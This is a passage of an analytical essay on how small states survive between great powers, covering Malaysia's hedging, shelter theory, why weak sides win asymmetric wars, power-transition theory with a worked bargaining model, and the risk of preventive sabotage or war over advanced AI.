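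Malaysia offers China and the United States mainly commercial benefits. China is its largest trading partner, and American firms are big investors in its chip industry, which does about 13 per cent of the world's chip packaging and testing. In April 2025 Donald Trump announced a 24 per cent tariff on Malaysian goods. Xi Jinping, China's leader, visited Kuala Lumpur two weeks later, and the two governments signed more than thirty agreements. The American tariff was 19 per cent when Trump came to Kuala Lumpur that October for a regional summit.

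In October 2025, President Donald Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed a trade agreement in Kuala Lumpur that kept the 19 per cent American tariff on Malaysian goods but exempted many products. If Washington restricted imports from another country on security grounds and notified Malaysia, Malaysia would adopt a measure with equivalent effect or agree to a timetable for one. The United States could end the agreement if Malaysia made a new trade deal with a country that endangered essential American interests. Two days later, also in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia and the other ASEAN members signed an upgraded trade agreement with China. In November, China's commerce ministry said it had grave concerns about the American deal.

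Malaysian ministers replied that they would act only where they shared the American concern. Former Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad accused the government of surrendering the country's independence. The wording allows either reading, which may be what Anwar wanted. But if Malaysia had to copy American restrictions on China, Washington would be deciding part of Malaysia's China policy. *The Feasibility and Future of Middle-state Hedging* (Kuik and Jamil, 2024), a study of Malaysia's China policy published a year earlier, argues that hedging ends when the circumstances that produced it fade. *Theorizing Hedging* (Kuik, 2026) attributes much of the variation in how states hedge to domestic politics, so two equally exposed governments might respond differently to the same pressure.

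### Small allies and the theory of shelter

A small state inside an alliance can still bargain. In *Lilliputians' Dilemmas* (1969), the American political scientist Robert Keohane defined a small power as a state whose leaders believe it can never, alone or in a small group, have a significant effect on the international system. Such a government has little reason to spend heavily on the alliance's defence, because its contribution hardly changes the result. Its larger allies cannot cut their own spending so easily, and they may also need its territory.

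Iceland, which has no army, used its strategic location against Britain. Between 1958 and 1976 it extended its exclusive fishing zone from 4 to 200 nautical miles, and Icelandic patrol boats cut the nets of British trawlers. Britain sent warships but gave way after Iceland threatened to close the base at Keflavik, from which American forces tracked Soviet submarines.

Baldur Thorhallsson, an Icelandic political scientist, thinks small states seek more than military protection. *The Theory of Shelter* (Thorhallsson and Steinsson, 2018) argues that they need larger states or international organisations to provide political, economic and societal shelter. Political shelter means diplomatic and military backing, economic shelter includes loans and access to markets, and societal shelter is contact with outside people and ideas. A small state wants this help to make a crisis less likely, to get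 through one, and to recover afterwards.

Iceland's banks collapsed in 2008, two years after the United States closed its Keflavik base. The US Federal Reserve had lent dollars to the central banks of Denmark, Norway and Sweden but refused Iceland. Thorhallsson and Steinsson compare Iceland with Ireland, which belonged to the European Union and the euro and got help sooner. Iceland had become less useful to the United States as the Soviet submarine threat receded, and so had less leverage.

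Shelter costs autonomy too, since the provider may attach conditions or interfere in the small state's politics. *Small states shelter diplomacy* distinguishes the theory from the usual view of bandwagoning, arguing that small states can keep a good deal of control because both sides benefit. But the theory remains underdeveloped and little tested. Its definition is also a problem because it requires the benefits to outweigh the costs for the small state. Estonia's treaty of 1939 would stop counting as shelter once it went wrong, so a government cannot use the theory to judge beforehand whether a protector is safe.

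### When the stronger state wants more

These strategies differ in how much autonomy the small state gives up. A hedging state gives up the least while the hedge lasts. It may mute a protest or award a contract for diplomatic reasons. A neutral state gives up allies and, in a long war around its borders, some of its freedom at home. A state that takes shelter may give up very little or almost as much as one that accommodates, depending on how easily it can leave. Through accommodation, Finland gave up its choice of allies and part of its say over who governed it, though far less than Hungary or Poland did.

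How much a small state must concede also depends on whether a rival power is nearby and on what the small state has to offer. Even with both, it can fail to protect itself if its neighbour will not settle for less than control. In 2010 Ukraine's parliament ruled out joining any military alliance and extended Russia's lease on the naval base at Sevastopol, in Crimea, to 2042. Ukraine also carried much of Russia's gas to Europe. In November 2013 President Viktor Yanukovych, under Russian pressure, put off an agreement with the European Union. Protests drove him from power in February 2014, and Russia seized Crimea within weeks, helped by the forces it already had there. Ukraine was still legally non-aligned at the time and did not repeal that status until December.

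Ukraine's new leaders had not applied to NATO when Russia acted against Ukraine, though Russia's defenders say it acted because they were about to join the West. The agreement with the European Union concerned trade and political ties, not defence, but Moscow wanted a say in those as well. In the autumn of 1939 the Estonian and Finnish governments could not reliably tell whether Stalin would be content with bases. When a neighbour will not settle for the concessions a small state can safely make, the small state has to submit or make the losses from conquest greater than the neighbour will accept.

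## How materially weak actors win wars

An asymmetric war is fought between sides with very unequal material resources. A weak state that cannot satisfy its neighbour with concessions may have to fight one. Its chances of winning are poor, but better than one would expect from its resources, and they improved over the last two centuries. When the weak side wins, it is usually because the strong side gives up, so the outcome depends heavily on the strong side's aims.

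### Two centuries of unequal wars

The best-known count of asymmetric wars is in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), by the American political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft. He measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's result, since large powers usually have commitments elsewhere, and called a war asymmetric if the ratio was still at least five to one, which means at least ten to one before halving. In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million in its armed forces, against North Vietnam's 19 million and 256,000. The ratio of strength was almost fifty to one after halving.

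Most of Arreguín-Toft's cases come from the Correlates of War lists and averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. They include colonial conquests and rebellions as well as wars between states. His later book, *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), extended the count to 200 wars between 1800 and 2003. The stronger side won 71.5 per cent of them, but its share fell from each fifty-year period to the next. The last column below comes from the article, which covers slightly fewer wars and ends in 1998.

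| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side | Won by the weaker side | Wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 20.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 34.9% | 16.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 51.2% | 22.2% |

Arreguín-Toft explains these results by the match between the two sides' strategies. A direct approach attacks the enemy's armed forces to destroy its capacity to fight, while an indirect approach attacks its will to fight. For a weak side, the indirect approach is guerrilla warfare, which avoids pitched battles and needs somewhere to hide and people willing to help. For a strong side, it is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, above all by attacking civilians.

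Ivan Arreguín-Toft argues that when both sides use the same approach, nothing shields the weak side from the other's superior resources, and it loses quickly. When the approaches differ, the war drags on and the strong side may tire of it. Strong sides won 76 per cent of the wars in which the approaches matched, while weak sides won 63 per cent of those in which they differed. Wars lasted 4.86 years on average when the approaches differed and 2.69 when they matched. Weak sides have won more often over time, which he attributes to what armies learned after 1945. The industrial powers trained for tank battles in Europe, and many rebel movements copied the long guerrilla war that Mao Zedong had fought in China.

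Weak sides won much more often when the two sides used opposite approaches, but the percentages in the last column imply that this happened in only about 22 of 170 wars. Weak sides won about 14 of those and about 35 of the other 148, so most of their victories came in wars they should have lost under this theory.

### Problems with the count

Some of the winners classed as weak were not weak in any ordinary sense. Arreguín-Toft's list counts China as the stronger side, because of its large population, in three wars it lost: the Second Opium War, the Sino-French War of 1884–1885 and the Sino-Japanese War of 1894–1895. Britain, France and Japan had modern warships, which the measure does not include.

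Arreguín-Toft's coding of bombing also favours his conclusion. He counts a bombing campaign that kills civilians as barbarism only if the attacker continues after its own assessments cast considerable doubt on whether the bombing works. This excludes campaigns that succeeded early, so the category is weighted towards failures. Another problem is that he reduces each war with several phases to a single pairing of strategies, using the last phase of the South African War of 1899–1902 and a rough average for Vietnam. He replies that this makes the test harder for his theory, because strong sides have more resources for changing strategy and the reduction hides their early failures.

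Stalemates and unfinished wars count as defeats for the strong side, which raises the weak side's share of wins, but counting a war as a strong-side victory too early lowers it. The table covers 198 wars, of which the strong side won 141, while the overall figure implies 143 wins in 200. The two extra wars are Afghanistan in 2002 and Iraq in 2003, so Arreguín-Toft must have counted both as victories for the strong side. Richardson (2011), in *Book Review*, noted that the United States was still fighting in Afghanistan with "no end in sight", and the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021.

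A weak actor can win because its opponent withdraws and still suffer far more than that opponent. The United States left Vietnam in 1973 with its own territory and government intact, while the war killed well over a million Vietnamese. Coding each war as won or lost also misses cases like the Winter War, in which Finland gave up land but kept its independence. Lists of wars leave out states that judged resistance hopeless and never fought, like Estonia in 1940, so they make a threatened weak state's odds look better than they are.

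Strong sides probably did become less likely to win over time, since most of these flaws affect every period. But their aims also changed. In the nineteenth century they were often annexing territory, and after 1945 they were more often propping up a friendly government or holding on to a colony that wanted to leave.

### Why the stronger side gives up

In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, published while the Vietnam War was still going on, the political scientist Andrew Mack (1975) argued that the two sides have unequal stakes. The weak side is fighting for its survival and the strong side is not, so for the strong side the war competes with everything else its government wants to do. Unless victory comes quickly, voters in a democracy or rival factions in a dictatorship will press for an end to the war. The weak side can therefore win by avoiding defeat for long enough.

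Arreguín-Toft accepts that strong states are politically vulnerable in this way but doubts that the weaker side is so consistently the more resolved one. Britain fought two small Boer republics in 1899 partly because its leaders had linked the Cape to the defence of India. American presidents came to believe that their country's credibility was at stake in Vietnam. Unequal stakes also cannot explain why strong states lose more often than they used to, since the gap in power in his cases stayed just as wide.

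In *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003), Gil Merom argues that a democracy can usually defeat insurgents if it is brutal enough, but that its educated citizens will accept neither the brutality nor the heavy losses among their own soldiers that would come from avoiding it. These citizens have influence because the state depends on them for soldiers. His main cases are France in Algeria and Israel in Lebanon. The argument fits Algeria well. In 1957 French paratroopers broke the rebel network in Algiers with the help of torture, and the revelations turned many people in France against the war. However, Arreguín-Toft points out that authoritarian states do not win wars more often than democracies do.

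Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson argued in 2009 that modern armies know too little about the people they are trying to control. Nineteenth-century soldiers marched on foot and got much of their food locally, so they talked to villagers. After the First World War, armies moved into vehicles and drew their supplies from distant depots, which made it harder to tell insurgents from civilians and so to reward or punish the right people. Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004 and found that the lighter one, which patrolled largely on foot around Mosul, did better than the mechanised one around Tikrit. But Tikrit was Saddam Hussein's home region, so the two areas were not equally hostile to begin with.

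If vehicles cut soldiers off from information, we might expect mechanised armies to kill more civilians by mistake. *Rage and the Machines?* (Mehrl 2023) found no relation between mechanisation and civilian deaths in conflicts from 1989 to 2016. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*, which summarises research on American and British units in Iraq, suggests considering an army's vehicles together with how commanders use them. Lyall and Wilson probably identified a real handicap, but vehicles may not be its main cause.

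Patricia Sullivan, an American political scientist, distinguishes aims that a strong state can achieve by brute force, such as seizing territory or overthrowing a government, from aims that depend on the target's compliance, such as making a government change its policy or a population accept a new ruler. A strong state can judge fairly well what a brute-force aim will require, but it is much harder to predict how long people will hold out against a demand. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's profile of her work, *Patricia L. Sullivan*, major powers' interventions with brute-force aims last 15 months on average, and 75 per cent succeed. Those that need compliance last 36 months on average, and fewer than half achieve their main aim.

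Sullivan built a model from all 122 wars and interventions since 1945 in which one of five major powers fought a weaker opponent. The University of Georgia reported that the model was right about 80 per cent of them. It estimated a 7 per cent chance of success for the Soviet Union in Afghanistan and a 93 per cent chance for the United States in the 1991 Gulf War. Sullivan already knew how these wars had ended, so the figures measure how well the model fits them and don't show that it could have forecast them. A government may also choose brute-force aims where it expects an easy fight.

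The remaining explanation is outside support, since guerrillas need weapons, money and a place to rest, and a neighbouring state can supply all three. Arreguín-Toft found that even weak sides without outside aid were three times as likely to win when the two sides' approaches differed as when they matched. Strategy therefore matters even without outside aid, though aid may matter too.

### Vietnam and two wars in Afghanistan

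In Vietnam the United States fought several kinds of war at once. It bombed the North from 1965 to 1968 to make Hanoi stop supporting the insurgency, but the support continued. On the ground, American troops won nearly every large battle. They did much worse against guerrillas, because they relied on artillery and air strikes that killed villagers and drove others to the enemy. The Phoenix programme, which used informers to find and kill or capture members of the Viet Cong's leadership, did more damage to the insurgency. Vietnam's later foreign minister, Nguyen Co Thach, admitted that it had "wiped out many of our bases".

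In one northern region of South Vietnam, the Marines placed small platoons in villages alongside local militia. This protected the inhabitants but took longer than the American public would accept. The guerrilla war exhausted the Americans, and their troops left in 1973. Two years later, regular North Vietnamese divisions with Soviet-built tanks captured Saigon.

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 to rescue a communist government, and left in February 1989 after about 15,000 of its soldiers had died. Its army was far more brutal than the Americans had been in Vietnam. Perhaps a million Afghans died and some five million fled, but the rebels kept their bases in Pakistan and their American weapons.

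The United States returned to Afghanistan in October 2001 and removed the Taliban within three months. It then spent almost twenty years helping a new government win the people's loyalty and control the country, which required their compliance. In February 2020 it agreed with the Taliban to withdraw. In the summer of 2021 many Afghan garrisons negotiated their surrender, and Kabul fell on 15 August.

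| Explanation | United States in Vietnam | Soviet Union in Afghanistan | United States in Afghanistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower stakes | Partly, though presidents feared for American credibility | Partly, though Afghanistan was a neighbour | Yes, above all after the killing of Osama bin Laden in 2011 |
| Democratic opposition | Mass protests and a hated draft | No free elections, and a censored press until the last years | Volunteer army and few protests |
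| Mechanised force without local knowledge | Heavy use of artillery and bombing | Armoured columns and bombing | Partly, with more light infantry and special forces |
| Aim that needed compliance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside support for the weak side | Soviet and Chinese arms, routes through Laos and Cambodia | American arms, bases in Pakistan | Bases in Pakistan |

Only the strong state's need for the population's compliance and its opponents' outside support are clearly present in all three wars. Democratic opposition shortened the Vietnam War, but there was little of it in the other two. Britain's success in Malaya between 1948 and 1960 helps show what was missing in these three defeats. Britain also needed the population's cooperation, but the communist insurgents had almost no outside help and drew most of their support from the Chinese minority. Britain defeated them partly by promising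 the country independence. A strong state can therefore achieve an aim that needs compliance if its opponents are isolated and it offers the rest of the population something they want.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

American aircraft and ships attacked the Houthis, the armed movement that controls northern Yemen, from 15 March to 6 May 2025. The Houthis had been firing at ships in the Red Sea. The campaign cost about $1 billion in munitions in its first month, and no American died in combat. It ended when Oman arranged a truce under which the Houthis would leave American vessels alone. They kept firing at Israel and sank two cargo ships in July. Arreguín-Toft counts a stalemate as a loss for the stronger side, so this would be an American loss, although Washington got part of what it wanted. The campaign shows that a strong state may settle for less than it wanted even when its soldiers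 are hardly in danger.

American forces captured Venezuela's president by brute force in a few hours in January 2026. The concessions Washington wants from his successors, however, require their compliance. Threatening another attack is cheaper than occupying the country, but the threat has to remain believable.

In Gaza, Israel wanted to destroy Hamas, which required force, and to recover hostages, which in most cases required Hamas's agreement. By the ceasefire of October 2025, Gaza's health ministry had recorded more than 67,000 deaths, and Israel held about half the territory. Hamas's gunmen quickly reappeared on the streets of the other half. Israel had killed most of Hamas's senior commanders, but Hamas could still recruit and police.

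### What an occupier wants

When an occupier depends on taxes, labour or consent, the population can withhold them. To apply the restraint condition, suppose that leaving a weak state alone is worth 30 to its neighbour, as in the earlier examples. The neighbour expects to seize 10 at once, then collect 5 per period in taxes and output while spending 2.5 on soldiers and officials. Seizure is then worth 32.5. If the inhabitants hide their harvests, strike and ambush patrols, reducing the takings to 4 and raising the costs to 3, seizure is worth only 19, less than leaving the state alone.

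If the neighbour wants the land without its people, it loses 5 at the start by expelling them and then gains 4.2 per period from its own settlers. Seizure is worth 32.8, and nobody is left to strike or hide grain. Resistance can still help by increasing the loss from expulsion, but it has to do so early, because the population has no time to wear the conqueror down.

An occupier's need for labour can keep some of a defeated people alive, as it did in German South West Africa, now Namibia. The Herero rose against German rule there in 1904. General Lothar von Trotha defeated them, drove them into a desert and ordered his troops to shoot any Herero man found within the colony. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, objected that the colony needed the Herero as cattle herders and labourers. Berlin cancelled the order after about two months, and German officials then put survivors in camps and made them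 work in terrible conditions. Historians often estimate that four-fifths of the Herero died.

In September 2023 Azerbaijan attacked the Armenian enclave of Nagorno-Karabakh, which it had blockaded for nine months, and won within a day. More than 100,000 Armenians, almost the whole population, left in about a week. Azerbaijan said that they could stay as citizens, but its control of the territory did not depend on whether they did. Armenia had stopped defending the enclave, and the Russian peacekeepers there did not intervene. The Armenians could hardly have fought a guerrilla war, because they had no sanctuary and Azerbaijan did not need them.

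Neighbouring states can make it harder to remove a population. When Donald Trump proposed in February 2025 that Gaza's population should move elsewhere, Egypt and Jordan refused to take them in. Both governments had reasons of their own, including fear for their stability, but their refusal left the plan with nowhere to send people.

### Whether brutality works

Russia fought from 1830 to 1859 to subdue the Muslim peoples of Chechnya and Dagestan. Its columns suffered badly in the beech forests, where Chechen marksmen could attack and disappear. The army then cut down the forests and brought up heavy guns to destroy the mountain strongholds, after which resistance soon collapsed. Arreguín-Toft treats the war as a case of barbarism defeating guerrilla warfare. But he also lists it among those in which conciliation, such as bribes or offers of amnesty, affected the result, so brutality was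 not the whole explanation.

To defeat the Boers, Britain burned farms and moved families into camps, where as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died. Many black Africans also died in separate camps. The Boer commanders surrendered in 1902. Within about five years Britain gave the former republics self-government, and in 1910 a Boer general, Louis Botha, became the first prime minister of South Africa.

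Arreguín-Toft concludes that barbarism can win a war, but overstates the case in claiming that it "invariably backfires" when the aim is long-term political control. Russia fought two more wars in Chechnya after the Soviet collapse and levelled much of the capital, Grozny. It still rules Chechnya through a local strongman whose government Moscow largely pays for.

Studies of individual villages also disagree. Lyall examined Russian shelling of Chechen villages between 2000 and 2005, much of it more or less random, and found in 2009 that insurgent attacks from the shelled villages fell by about a quarter compared with similar villages nearby. In Vietnam, by contrast, Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas found in 2011 that bombing South Vietnamese hamlets shifted control towards the Viet Cong. In a 2018 study, Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin compared nearly identical hamlets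 that were bombed to different degrees because the computer program American planners used had rounded their security scores to different grades. The more heavily bombed hamlets became more active in the insurgency.

Alexander Downes suggested in 2007 that indiscriminate violence works best where the population and territory are small and the insurgents have no outside support. This fits Chechnya and the Boer republics better than Vietnam. But Gaza is small and blockaded, and Hamas survived there for two years. The research does not show that indiscriminate violence generally fails, so a weak population cannot rely on its attacker's self-interest to prevent it.

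### What automated forces would change

Weak sides have done best against an opponent that suffered casualties, wanted cooperation and had less at stake. Automated forces would most directly reduce the casualties. A government that sent machines instead of conscripts would depend less on the citizens whom Merom credits with restraining it. Recent wars suggest this effect is limited. Fewer than 25 Americans a year died in Afghanistan from 2015 to 2020, but the United States still left because the money and attention seemed better spent elsewhere. Cheap machines could also reduce the money and attention required. An army that could garrison a country for decades at little expense would not need to win quickly, and the weak side would lose the advantage that Mack thought decisive.

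Automated surveillance could also supply some of the local knowledge that Lyall and Wilson found missing. Cameras, telephone records and drones can help identify who planted a bomb, but they are less useful for finding a mayor whom people will obey. The Americans had a great deal of such equipment in Afghanistan and still lost the war.

If machines could run the mines, farms and ports, an occupier would need less cooperation from the population. It could do without local labour, which would bring it closer to the position of a conqueror who wants empty land. It would still need people's agreement if it wanted a friendly government, a loyal province or a market for its goods.

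Automation would not by itself raise the strong side's stakes or stop other states from helping the weak. It could make that help more effective, since a protector can send machines without sending soldiers, and Ukraine has used cheap drones to hold off a larger army. But this advantage depends on the weak side or its allies having good enough machines. A population without them, facing an occupier that doesn't need its work or its consent, would have few ways left to make the occupation difficult.

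## Power transitions and the danger of changing gaps in power

When the weak side wins an asymmetric war, it usually does so by outlasting its opponent, which works only if delay favours it. A state that expects to be much weaker in a few years has a reason to fight at once. In 1914 Russia was starting a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40 per cent by 1917. Germany's foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had urged him that spring to bring on a war while Germany could still win it. Historians disagree about how far fear of Russia's growing strength drove Germany's decisions in July.

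A large gap in power that stays the same creates no such deadline. In *Dangerous Dyads* (1992), the American political scientist Stuart Bremer compared pairs of states between 1816 and 1965 and found that war was less likely when one was much more powerful than the other. The weaker state usually gives way, so peace is often on the stronger state's terms. When the gap is changing, the two sides may no longer agree on who should give way, or may expect to disagree soon.

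### Parity and dissatisfaction

Power transition theory concerns rising states that approach or overtake the dominant state in strength. A. F. K. Organski set it out in *World Politics* (1958) against the common view that an even balance of power keeps the peace. He pictured states as a pyramid with one dominant state at the top, which shapes the international order to suit itself and its friends. States industrialise at different times, so a large country lower down can catch up through its own growth, without conquest. Organski expected a major war when such a country reached rough parity with the dominant state and was dissatisfied with the order. A satisfied country could overtake the dominant state peacefully, and a weak one could do little even if it was dissatisfied.

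Organski and Jacek Kugler tested this in *The War Ledger* (1980). They measured power by national output and compared the strongest states in pairs over successive periods of about twenty years, beginning in 1860. Among the pairs contending for the top position, they found no wars in the ten cases where the two states were unequal, or where they were equal and neither was overtaking the other. They found wars in five of the ten cases where one state was overtaking the other.

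This pattern is striking, but it rests on very few wars, and the two world wars each involved several pairs of states at once. Half the overtakings were peaceful, so parity cannot be the whole cause. The theory then depends on dissatisfaction, which is hard to observe before a war begins. The American economy passed Britain's in the 1870s, and the two countries did not fight. Organski explained this by saying that the United States broadly accepted the order Britain had made. That is reasonable, but if we infer satisfaction from the absence of war, no case could count against the theory.

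Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner tried to fix this in *Power Parity, Commitment to Change, and War* (1996). They treated an unusually fast military build-up as a sign that a state wanted to change the order, and found that war was most likely when such a build-up coincided with parity. But a state may also arm quickly because it expects to be attacked, so some of these build-ups may have been responses to an approaching war. In *Regions of War and Peace* (2002), Lemke applied the theory to local rivalries among weaker states and found similar effects in several regions, but a much weaker one in Africa. Parity therefore seems to matter outside the contest for world leadership, though less consistently than Organski's pyramid suggests.

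*The War Ledger* also found that defeated great powers usually recovered their expected position within fifteen to twenty years, a recovery Organski and Kugler called the "phoenix factor". Germany, for example, was beaten in 1918 but had conquered most of Western Europe by 1940. This finding should discourage anyone from starting a war to stop a rival's rise.

Their explanation of who starts the war is less convincing. They expected the challenger, usually still the weaker side, to attack. But a rising state's chances improve every year, so it would normally do better to wait, while the declining state has a reason to hurry.

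### Allison's sixteen cases

The American political scientist Graham Allison brought power transitions to a wide audience in *Destined for War* (2017), a book about the United States and China. He started from the Greek historian Thucydides, who wrote that the growth of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta made their war inevitable. Allison's research group at Harvard listed sixteen cases from the past five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and counted twelve that ended in war.

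| Period | Ruling power | Rising power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 15th century | Portugal | Spain | No war |
| First half of the 16th century | France | Habsburgs | War |
| 16th and 17th centuries | Habsburgs | Ottoman Empire | War |
| First half of the 17th century | Habsburgs | Sweden | War |
| Mid to late 17th century | Dutch Republic | England | War |
| Late 17th to mid-18th century | France | Great Britain | War |
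| Late 18th and early 19th centuries | United Kingdom | France | War |
| Mid-19th century | France and United Kingdom | Russia | War |
| Mid-19th century | France | Germany | War |
| Late 19th and early 20th centuries | China and Russia | Japan | War |
| Early 20th century | United Kingdom | United States | No war |
| Early 20th century | United Kingdom, with France and Russia | Germany | War |
| Mid-20th century | Soviet Union, France and United Kingdom | Germany | War |
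| Mid-20th century | United States | Japan | War |
| 1940s to 1980s | United States | Soviet Union | No war |
| 1990s to the present | United Kingdom and France | Germany | No war |

We cannot infer from twelve wars in sixteen cases that a rising power has a 75 per cent chance of war with a ruling one. The cases are not a random sample of rivalries, and a different choice of powers or dates would change the total. Steve Chan's *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020) criticises the list on these grounds, among others. Germany also appears four times as the rising power and the Habsburgs three times in all, so many of the cases are episodes in the same long quarrels. The list also lacks a comparison group. European great powers fought so often in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries that we would expect many wars between them even if their relative strength had stayed constant.

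Several entries fit the description poorly. Japan dominated much of East Asia in 1941, but its output was less than a quarter of America's, so it was nowhere near displacing the United States. When Britain and France fought Russia in the Crimea to stop it expanding at the Ottoman Empire's expense, Russian industry was falling further behind theirs. Germany has risen since 1990 inside NATO and the European Union, where war with Britain or France was never a serious prospect. The opening example is doubtful too. The historian Donald Kagan argued in 1969 that Athenian power had not been growing in the years before the war with Sparta.

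The list is more useful for showing change over time. Twelve of the fourteen cases before 1945 ended in war, and neither of the two since then has. Nuclear weapons probably explain much of the absence of war in the Cold War case, while alliance and trade explain more of it in Germany's. Two cases are far too few to establish how safe a transition between nuclear powers would be.

### Why the two sides cannot agree

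Japan's attack in 1941 makes more sense as the act of a state that expected to become weaker relative to its rivals. The United States had supplied most of Japan's oil but stopped that summer, leaving Japan with reserves for perhaps two years. Congress had also voted in 1940 to expand the American navy by about 70 per cent. Japanese leaders doubted they could win a long war but expected their position to be hopeless if they waited.

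War destroys lives and wealth, so there should usually be some division of the prize that both sides would prefer to fighting. James Fearon, an American political scientist, asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why they sometimes fail to reach it. One reason is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has a motive to exaggerate that strength. Another is the commitment problem, in which a state that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise not to use that strength. Fearon pointed out that a declining state may go to war even if it does not fear an attack, because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger.

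Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 in every period, such as the revenue of a province. The declining state would win a war now with probability *p*, and a war in the next period with probability *q*, which is lower. The winner keeps the prize for good, and fighting costs the declining state *c* once. It values each period at a fraction *d* of the one before, as in the restraint condition. War now is worth

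*p*/(1−*d*) − *c*

The rising state can try to buy peace. The most it can hand over today is the whole prize, worth 1. After that it will be stronger and will concede only as much as the declining state could get by fighting then. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + *d*(*q*/(1−*d*) − *c*)

The declining state fights when the first value is greater than the second. With *d* = 0.9, *c* = 1 and *p* = 0.6, war now is worth 6 − 1 = 5. For different values of *q*, the table gives the best possible peace and the first-period payment that would make the declining state content to wait.

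| Chance of winning later (*q*) | War now | Best possible peace | Payment needed now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (no change) | 5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | Peace |
| 0.58 | 5 | 5.32 | 0.68 | Peace |
| 0.55 | 5 | 5.05 | 0.95 | Peace, barely |
| 0.50 | 5 | 4.6 | 1.4 | War |
| 0.40 | 5 | 3.7 | 2.3 | War |

The limit is a *q* of about 0.544. Below it, the rising state would have to give up more than the whole prize in one period. It would be willing to promise larger shares from its future gains, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was strong.

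Robert Powell developed this point in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power. If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.4 in ten steps of 0.02, the payment needed in each period never exceeds 0.68, and a series of concessions can keep the peace. The same fall in a single step leads to war. A weaker state whose chance is about to drop from 0.3 to 0.1 also fights, because war now is worth 2 and the best peace only 1. A state that has always had a chance of 0.1, and expects to keep it, has nothing to gain from fighting.

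Raising the cost of war makes little difference at first. If *c* doubles to 2, the limit moves only from about 0.544 to 0.533, because the cost also reduces what the declining state could get by fighting later. At a cost of 6, even an immediate war is worth nothing to the declining state, so it would do no worse by conceding the whole prize. Nuclear weapons can have this effect.

The calculation assumes that both sides know *p* and *q* and, less plausibly, that the rising state will use all the strength it gains. Britain did not expect the United States to take everything it could, and was largely right. If the declining state expects restraint, whether from habit, shared institutions or trade, its future is worth more than *q* alone would imply. Among Wendt's friends and enemies, only enemies would need to fight over the same shift in power.

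### Sabotage and war over AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks. If the first country to build it gained enormous military and economic advantages, other states would face a very large fall in *q*. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from this danger, but consider AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for dominance through such a system, and call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a model's training to bombing the buildings that house its computers. Knowing this, each government would hesitate to make such a bid.

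Sabotage is an attractive answer to the commitment problem because it could stop the shift in power without a full war, but only if the attack succeeds and the victim responds mildly. In the model's terms, it would then keep *q* close to *p* at a much smaller *c*.

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, doubts both. He had already criticised the idea in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither China nor the United States could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Neither could easily tell when its rival had reached the point that justified an attack, so each would grow more suspicious of the other. He also disputes the comparison with the nuclear stand-off, which was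 stable because neither side could disarm the other, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be permanently ready to strike first.

Mazarr's criticism of the threat is strong when the threat is a campaign to destroy a whole industry, but weaker when it is a cyberattack that delays one project by three months. Such a delay might matter a great deal in a close race, though it would have to be repeated, much as Organski's defeated great powers had to be defeated again.

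Burdette and Demelash (2025), in the RAND paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios and judged the probability of preventive war over AI to be low in absolute terms. They thought states were relatively more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes its four main variables in his newsletter *Import AI 430*: the kind of shift that leaders expect, how well preventive action would work, what it would cost, and whether they think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

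The model shows why a state that already had a monopoly might be more dangerous than a follower. Suppose the leader's chance of winning a war is 0.9 but will fall to 0.6 when a rival catches up, and its lead limits its losses from fighting to 0.5. War is then worth 8.5 to the leader, and the best peace is worth 5.95. A follower whose chance is about to fall from 0.4 to 0.1 has just as strong a motive, but if attacking the leader would bring losses of 4, war is worth nothing to it. These numbers are assumptions, and the United States had a similar motive during its nuclear monopoly but did not act on it.

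In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that leaders will act on what they believe about AI, which may differ a good deal from what it can do. He adds that China might be content to let American companies go first and copy them quickly, and would then have little reason to attack. In the same volume, Fearon doubts that AGI would let any state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, because nobody could test such an attack beforehand and the defender could use decoys, move its launchers at random or find other ways to deliver a bomb.

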